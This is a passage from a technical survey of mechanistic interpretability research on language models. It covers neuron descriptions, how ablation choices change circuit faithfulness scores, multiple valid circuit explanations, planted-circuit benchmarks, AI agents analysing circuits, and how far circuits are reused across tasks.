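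Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Their descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, where the researchers found most of the neurons' influence.

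AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which another model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were 95% accurate, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. A description such as "places in the western United States" could score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because few random passages mention Utah or Nevada.

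When a neuron rarely fires, a highly accurate judge can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. The judge would then flag about 51 of every 1,000 passages, only about one of them correctly.

Two harder tests are more informative. In the first, the judge used the description to estimate a neuron's activity on each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable harm from ablating the neuron. In the second, new texts written with the help of the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Such a description must capture something that drives the neuron, though the neuron may also respond to other things. Both tests concern individual neurons, so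 they do not show how well the descriptions would predict a computation that involves hundreds of them.

### From readable neurons to readable computations

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, collects several responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

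These responses came before the study of Qwen3.6. After it appeared, testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the results depend heavily on which texts the researchers test. The pseudonymous critic asked for tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and for explanations that predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The last standard is useful because a "Colorado" neuron that fires in a text about Colorado may reveal little that isn't already clear from the text.

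Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some support from outside Goodfire for using single neurons as units of analysis. Working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, they looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the Gospels, and in both cases it promotes "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not rule out neurons contributing unrelated concepts at different times.

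Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so the fact's storage was distributed but still readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons can therefore be useful even without a full account of how they work together.

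A short, accurate description of one neuron can still miss the algorithm it belongs to, as with the neurons that add numbers in Llama 3.1 8B. Analysing only MLP neurons also leaves out attention, which performs most of the computation in induction and name picking. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, describes MLP blocks as already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for the residual stream and attention.

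## Whether the tests identify the real mechanism

The evidence for most of the circuits described so far comes from faithfulness scores. A high score can be misleading because it may depend on how researchers ran the test, other circuits may score just as well, or the circuit might fail a stricter test. Researchers have therefore built networks whose circuits they know in advance, along with a common benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits.

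### How the procedure changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their name-picking circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* how much this figure depends on the test procedure. They list six choices that researchers make when designing such a test, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, and what to replace them with. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

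They then repeated the test on the name-picking circuit with different choices:

- Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections but ablated whole heads. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores. When the test also kept token positions separate, which is closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, the median score was well over 100%.
- Replacing outputs with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
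- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at specified ones, consistently lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more corrupted prompts raised them. Wang and colleagues had used about seven for each sentence template.

A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3.0 and 1.5. Both sets of margins average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores.

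In this example, the circuit matches the model on average but not on either prompt. The real circuit's scores also varied widely around their average. The middle half covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme scores mostly come from the metric. Faithfulness divides the circuit's preference between two answers by the model's, so it can become enormous when the model barely prefers either answer. If the model's preference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, although neither number is unusual. This accounts well for the outliers, but probably less well for the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

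The choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the transformer works. One of these transformers calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. One of its connections only gives an attention head the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Inserting the connection's value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

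Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but tested search methods that insert values from other inputs, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, and had every method score individual connections, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same applies to name picking. Under zero ablation, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, whereas under mean ablation the averaged activations outside the circuit supply that information. Readers therefore need to know the ablation method to interpret a score of 87%.

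### Many explanations for one network

Two circuits with the same score can also describe different mechanisms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is, and accepts either.

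The researchers first tried every possible circuit and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fitted the neurons' activations. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. Changing those neurons had to alter the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would.

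The search found 85 perfect circuits in the network, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Both candidate algorithms also matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the choice to one either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these could complete a valid circuit for the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

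The experiment may overstate the problem for language models. A circuit only had to give the right answers by itself to count as an explanation. A test of completeness might have excluded some circuits that left out parts the network uses. The number of explanations also fell as a network learned more logic gates at once, up to four, and language models learn far more than that. But Méloux and colleagues point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

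Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search with new examples. EAP-IG, the standard attribution method, often returns a noticeably different circuit when it uses another random sample of the same kind of sentence. Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace some of this to how it calculates scores. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient. Their own method, CEAP, moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and pairs each change with the gradient at that step:

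score = sum over steps of (change in the activation at that step · gradient at that step)

Suppose an activation rises by 1 during the first half of the steps, when the gradient is 0, and then stays still while the gradient is 2. The change never affects the output, and CEAP gives it a score of 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 1, by the average gradient, also 1, and gives it a score of 1. In tests on four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

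A better formula can't remove all the variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that a component's importance differs from one input to another even when researchers measure it exactly, though they had the resources to check this only in GPT-2 small and on two tasks. The study also counts all connections equally, so a circuit could still have a stable core, with only the less important connections changing. *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the examples change slightly.

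One response is that an explanation is useful if it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, even if another explanation does so equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but predict the same results.

This is a reasonable position if the rival explanations agree wherever people intend to use them. Explanations of an XOR network can hardly disagree about its answers, because there are only four possible inputs. But a language model can receive any text, so two circuits that agree on one set of sentences may predict different answers on another. Predictions about new kinds of prompt, like those made from the bracket circuit, can then help researchers choose between them.

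### Formal hypothesis tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. The researchers accepted anything between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
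- Minimality: removing any connection should have more effect than removing most of the random connections that the researchers add to the circuit for comparison.

The tests covered two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Two of those four were in GPT-2 small: the name-picking circuit and the one that completes "from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The other two, from small models without MLP blocks, were an induction circuit and a circuit that predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

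| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | None (identical by design) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Name picking | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Larger year | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The last result is unclear because Shi and colleagues list the Python circuit as minimal in their main results but write in an appendix that it is not. According to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections mattered significantly more than random ones.

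Failing the equivalence test does not prove that a circuit is wrong. A circuit that reached 99% of the model's performance on every input would fail, because it would never do better than the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence, because it means only that the data did not reveal a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one. The independence test that the induction circuit passed used only 40 text sequences.

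The failures on minimality are easier to interpret. Removing about half of the connections in the larger-year circuit, or about 20% of those in the name-picking circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Yet both circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The researchers had evidently found important parts of the model, but had also included parts that the task did not need.

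### Networks with planted circuits

Tracr builds transformers whose circuits are known, but they are unlike trained ones. For example, most of their weights are zero. A method that works on them may fail on a real model, or the reverse. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance. Tracr programs supplied 85 of the circuits, and the other was a simplified version of the name-picking circuit.

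Training minimised a weighted sum of three errors:

loss = wrong answers + mismatch inside the circuit + influence from outside the circuit

To measure the mismatch, the researchers replaced the activation of one circuit component with its value on a second input and made the same change to the corresponding step of the program. The network's output should then match the program's. For the third error, they made such replacements in components outside the circuit, which should not change the output. An earlier training method did not include this third error, and components outside the intended circuit affected the answer.

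The resulting weights looked much more like those of ordinary trained networks. In tests on 16 of the models, the best search method was ACDC, which ablates connections one at a time. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, while plain EAP did poorly. ACDC clearly did better than subnetwork probing, which learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison of those two methods, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, was inconclusive.

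These rankings may not carry over to language models. The planted models had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they followed the program perfectly, and this puts some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Each model also does only one task. Some components outside the planted circuits affected the answer under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct, though zero ablation is known to be unreliable.

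### A common benchmark

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues covers name picking, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It tests circuits on a private set of prompts, which for name picking includes names and objects missing from the public data. It also includes one model with a planted name-picking circuit, so researchers can compare how faithful a method's circuits are with how well the method finds the planted circuit.

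In the table below, recovery is the chance that a method ranks a connection from the planted circuit above one from outside it, so guessing should score about 0.5. Distance is the area between the faithfulness curve and the line at 1.

| Method | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) | Distance, name picking in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
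| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending token vectors | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at recovering the planted circuit. EAP with mean ablation had nearly the opposite result. Faithfulness and recovery were measured on different models, and exact patching used fewer examples because it is slow, so this is only a hint that a method can find faithful circuits without finding the correct one. It is still a good reason not to treat the most faithful circuit as the true one.

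*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published in November 2025, adds eight methods from three teams. Some scores had little room left to improve. For name picking in GPT-2 small, the best new methods matched the distance of 0.02 that exact patching had already achieved. On the harder set of school science questions, the best distance for Llama 3.1 8B was still 0.18, from plain EAP.

The gains were larger on the measure that rewards finding parts that help performance. For name picking in GPT-2 small, averaging the scores of four methods gave 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching. Another team resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept switching between positive and negative. Success on GPT-2 small, the most studied model, does not reliably predict success on other models. A method that scores whole paths from input to output had a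 distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 small, where lower is better, but 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

Finding the right components doesn't show what they represent. A second part of the benchmark tests this for specific variables, such as the 1 carried in addition. Adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If certain directions in the residual stream hold this information, copying the values along them from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

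Mueller and colleagues tried a method that learns such directions from examples of the intended effect. At its best layer in Llama 3.1 8B, it worked in 65% of cases for carrying a 1 in addition. For the easier science questions, it reached 99% for the letter of the answer and 84% for the answer's position in the list. The lower figure for carrying could mean that the method missed the right directions, or that Llama does not carry a 1, which would fit the evidence that it adds with circles. Across the benchmark, features from sparse autoencoders were no better for this purpose than the ordinary entries of the activation vectors.

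### Circuit analysis by AI agents

Automated methods can find a circuit, but people usually still have to work out what its components do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received a circuit and 20 prompts for the circuit's task. It could examine attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts, and it made an average of 14 tool calls per component. The researchers tested it on six published circuits and had GPT-5 match its explanations to those in the original papers.

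The explanations often agreed with the published ones. But a simpler system, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments, did about as well.

One possible reason is that Claude already knew some of the answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the name-picking circuit without giving it any data, it listed the classes of heads with their layers and numbers. It named all four S-inhibition heads correctly, but its list of duplicate-token heads included two that are not in the published class. During the analysis itself, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, mostly used different terms from the paper, and gave imperfect explanations, so its results alone would not have revealed this prior knowledge. For another task, it could guess an algorithm close to the published one without seeing any results.

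To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's accuracy at picking names fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not simply reciting from memory. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern or because it relied on memory for the rest.

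The published explanations are not always a reliable standard either, so an agent that disagrees with one may be right. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their QK or OV matrices should hardly affect the model's predictions. By this measure, the groups of heads in the original papers were much more coherent than random groups, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the group's description is correct.

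Planted circuits are another way to avoid memorisation. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the InterpBench models and left out name picking because agents might remember it. Their agent observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention. They ran the agent with four language models, and also gave three of these a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The paper describing that circuit came out after the three models' reported training cutoffs.

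| Model behind the agent | Role category right | Task identified | Code ran without error | Llama-3-8B components: right, partly right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6, 3, 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8, 2, 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1, 2, 7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The first three models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but had most of their trouble testing those roles. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the proposed role.

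An agent could also give a correct answer without studying the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

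Gemini was the best at identifying tasks in the planted circuits but by far the worst on the circuit from Llama-3-8B. It often labelled components whose output correlated with the answer as causes of it, although interventions showed that some of these components had little effect.

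## Whether a circuit holds across prompts and tasks

Circuit analysis is much more useful if tasks share circuits, or at least large pieces of them, because if each task had its own circuit, the full set would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Researchers have found this kind of overlap, most clearly between picking a name and picking a colour. But a single high-scoring circuit can combine two different mechanisms, and circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks overlap heavily even when the tasks have little in common.

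### From names to colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares name picking with a task about coloured objects. It uses GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does badly on the second task. The prompt for that task gives one solved example, then lists three coloured objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

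The researchers first found that GPT-2 medium picks names much as GPT-2 small does. They then traced how it picks a colour:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads detect the earlier mention.
2. At the final token, heads that they call content gatherers attend to the second "pencil" and bring forward information about which object the question concerns.
3. Mover heads, largely the same ones that copy names, attend to the colours and copy one of them.

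In name picking, the repeated word signals what the mover heads should avoid, whereas in the colour task it signals what they should look for. Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads at each stage. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Name picking also used three S-inhibition heads and a negative mover head, while the colour task also used three content gatherers.

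Some pairs of tasks overlap less. The researchers also traced circuits in the same model for the larger-year task and for naming a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits also belonged to the name or colour circuit. These percentages are only roughly comparable with the 78%, because they use a different denominator and count MLP blocks, which the researchers did not trace for names and colours. The components that the capitals task shared with the name and colour tasks were all mover heads, which makes sense if such heads copy an answer to the output whatever the task.

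### Redirecting four heads

The S-inhibition heads were active in the colour task but did not help. They attended to all three colours, including the right one, and to the answer in the solved example. The negative mover head put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which usually means a head is contributing little.

Merullo and colleagues made these four heads behave as they do in name picking by forcing each head, at the final token, to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours, "black" and "yellow" in the example. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Redirecting only the three S-inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and redirecting only the negative mover raised it to 78.1%.

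The gain in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was almost certain to raise accuracy.

The effect on the mover heads is more informative, because the researchers did not change those heads directly. Once the S-inhibition heads attended to the wrong colours, the mover heads attended to those colours less, as expected from the name-picking circuit, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore works in both tasks, even though GPT-2 medium uses it poorly when choosing a colour.

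In larger models, the two tasks shared fewer heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer in each task and found that five were the same in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten name-picking heads in GPT-2 XL also acted as mover heads on the colour task, and a fifth acted as a negative mover. A larger model has more heads that can do a given job, so counting shared heads may miss a shared algorithm. The researchers chose the colour task because its solution seemed similar to name picking, so 78% is not an estimate of the overlap between two arbitrary tasks.

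### A faithful circuit for two tasks at once

The usual search returns one circuit for each set of prompts, even if the model handles some of the prompts differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested sets of prompts that mixed two different tasks. One set mixed addition with entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name what one of the boxes contains.

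One study used EAP-IG to find three circuits in Llama 3.1 8B: one from addition prompts, one from entity-binding prompts, and one from an equal mix of both. Each circuit kept the 5% of the model's edges that scored highest.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
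| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, which suggests that the model solves the two tasks in different ways. The mixed circuit is faithful to both tasks. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The search mostly combined the two single-task circuits rather than finding a mechanism that both tasks use.

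This can happen because the search averages attribution scores over all the prompts. Suppose an edge scores 1 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average of 0.5 may still be higher than that of nearly every other edge. The circuit then includes important edges from both tasks, especially when it can contain tens of thousands of edges, as it can here.

All ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai, Geva and Yao tested with EAP-IG followed this pattern, as did seven of the nine tested with plain EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so the search had effectively found a circuit for only one task. Mixing is therefore not certain, but someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could not tell that it combined two mechanisms.

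### When the same task changes form

Researchers rarely mix two tasks on purpose, but they may do so by accident if a model handles versions of one task differently. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some changed the difficulty, for example by naming three people instead of two. Others changed the wording or the kind of thing mentioned, such as using "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of "Mary" and "John".

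They found a separate circuit for each variant and then tested it on other variants of the same task. For circuits C(i) and C(j), found on variants i and j, they measured

shortfall from i to j = faithfulness of C(j) on variant j − faithfulness of C(i) on variant j

Both terms use the same test prompts, so a variant that is simply harder does not automatically produce a shortfall. A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, typically about 0.06. Across three models, this gave 136 pairs:

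| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name picking | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mainly reflect that task. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, which fits a general copying mechanism such as induction. However, these variants differed only in how much earlier context the model had to match. The two failures on the addition task were also tiny, at about 0.03.

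One set of entity-binding prompts placed eight objects in eight lettered boxes, such as a fan in box E and an egg in box V. The variants differed only in whether the question concerned the first box mentioned, the second, and so on. On questions about the eighth box, Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for those questions scored 0.93, but its circuit for the first box scored 0.27, a shortfall of 0.66. In the other direction there was no shortfall at all. On questions about the first box, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 and the first-box circuit 0.80. (The main text of the paper gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results show 0.80.)

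Someone who studied only questions about the first box would therefore not understand well how Qwen answers questions about the eighth and last box. The eighth-box circuit might contain everything needed for the first box plus extra parts, or the model might use two partly overlapping mechanisms.

A third explanation is that one search found a better circuit. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for passive name-picking sentences, such as "John was given a drink by", scored 0.52 on those sentences, while a circuit for active sentences scored 0.85 on them. The search on passive sentences probably missed useful edges. Since EAP-IG often returns different circuits for different samples of the same kind of prompt, some of the 86 one-way results may reflect unreliable searches. The threshold for failure does not allow for this, because the researchers resampled only the test prompts and kept the circuits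 fixed.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. Replacing names with letters caused failures in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls were 0.27 for the name circuit on letters and 0.13 for the letter circuit on names. Some of the other failures were marginal. On questions about the fourth box, Qwen's eighth-box circuit scored 0.92 and its fourth-box circuit scored 0.98, a gap that only just exceeded the threshold.

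Even these seven pairs shared many edges. Their overlap, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58, and random circuits of this size by about 0.03. This is compatible with the finding that when both names occur twice, GPT-2 small uses the same heads but needs extra connections between those heads.

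### Grouping the examples first

Rai, Geva and Yao propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method works as follows:

1. Calculate every edge's attribution score separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Group prompts whose marked edges are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Search for a separate circuit in each group, with any existing method.

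The algorithm receives no task labels. When the researchers mixed prompts from several tasks, each group still contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 small, circuits for groups of repeated-sequence prompts scored near zero on almost all name-picking prompts, and circuits for groups of name-picking prompts scored near zero on almost all repeated-sequence prompts. Circuits for random groups worked fairly well on both, so it was impossible to tell from their scores that there were two tasks.

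The method was less reliable within a single task. It largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. In four of these pairs, the circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two when the prompts were grouped at random. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups, because the automatic rule that worked across tasks divided single tasks too finely.

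The groups are therefore best treated as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism. Differences in attribution scores might instead reflect differences in wording, and a researcher still has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

### Measuring reuse and specificity

A circuit that transfers well could still be uninformative if it would transfer to any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore say that a task's circuit should be both consistent, with mostly the same parts appearing from one example to the next, and specific, with parts that matter more for that task than for others.

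To measure consistency, they found a separate circuit for each prompt by taking the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores. The task circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. Reuse is then the average share of a prompt circuit that the task circuit covers:

reuse = average over prompts of (parts in both the prompt circuit and the task circuit / parts in the prompt circuit)

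Suppose three prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Parts a, b and c each appear in at least two of the three, so they form the task circuit. It covers 3/4 of the first prompt's circuit, 3/4 of the second and 2/4 of the third, so reuse is about 67%.

For specificity, they ablated the task's own circuit and then, separately, the circuit of each other task:

specificity gap = fall in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average fall without another task's circuit

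Suppose removing a model's addition circuit lowers its accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the circuits for two other tasks instead lowers it by 50 and 60 points. The gap is the first drop minus the average of the other two, or 60 − 55 = 5 points. A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit is no more important to that task than the other circuits are.

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, name picking, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They ran the analysis once with heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They scored the parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

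| Parts and scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are specific but not consistent. Ablating either kind generally did more damage than ablating random parts of the same number and type, so both usually mattered. A test of whether a circuit is necessary would therefore not distinguish them. These results came from setting ablated parts to zero, but using average values instead led to the same conclusions.

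The two scoring methods agreed only weakly. Their scores for heads and MLP blocks had a rank correlation of 0.36. The circuits they produced for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. The choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task did, which makes it hard to treat any single overlap figure as a fact about the model.

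### Why large parts overlap and small parts vary

Much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so a prompt circuit contains 24 of them. EAP-IG mostly chose MLP blocks, and the model has only 26, so the circuits for any two tasks were almost bound to overlap heavily. Ablating most of a model's MLP blocks is also likely to ruin its performance on any task, and once accuracy has fallen as far as it can, the specificity gap cannot show which circuit mattered more.

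This does not explain the whole result. In the Llama and Qwen models, most of the parts in the circuits were heads, yet the EAP-IG gap was still below 3 points. Li and Subramani also built stricter circuits, containing only parts that appeared for every prompt, and divided each pair of task circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to one task. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts exclusive to one task generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. The parts exclusive to addition, however, were clearly specialised. When they were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on sums and 25% on the other tasks.

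In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which may do general work such as turning tokens into more useful representations. The other three were attention heads. One attended mainly to the start of the text, and another attended to digits in sums, truth values in logic problems and names in name picking. That head seems to locate whatever matters for the task, but this function doesn't explain how the model adds.

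The low reuse of neurons can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with features from sparse autoencoders, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Removing the 256 features that many name-picking prompts shared left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's most important features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

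A circuit that copies "Mary" and one that copies "Courtney" might use the same heads but different features for the names. If so, a model could use one algorithm for all prompts and still reuse few features across them. Averaging over prompts removes the features that carry the answer. A full description of such a circuit has to include both the operation that stays the same and the content that changes, and neither a list of heads nor a list of neurons does this.

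### Shared algorithms and shared machinery

Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse, including Merullo and colleagues' study of names and colours, could not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This is a fair criticism of the 78% figure, but it applies less well to the rest of the study. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads, so MLP blocks could not inflate the overlap, and they found much less overlap with two unrelated tasks. They also showed that the S-inhibition heads influence the mover heads in the same way in the name and colour tasks, which a list of shared parts could not establish.

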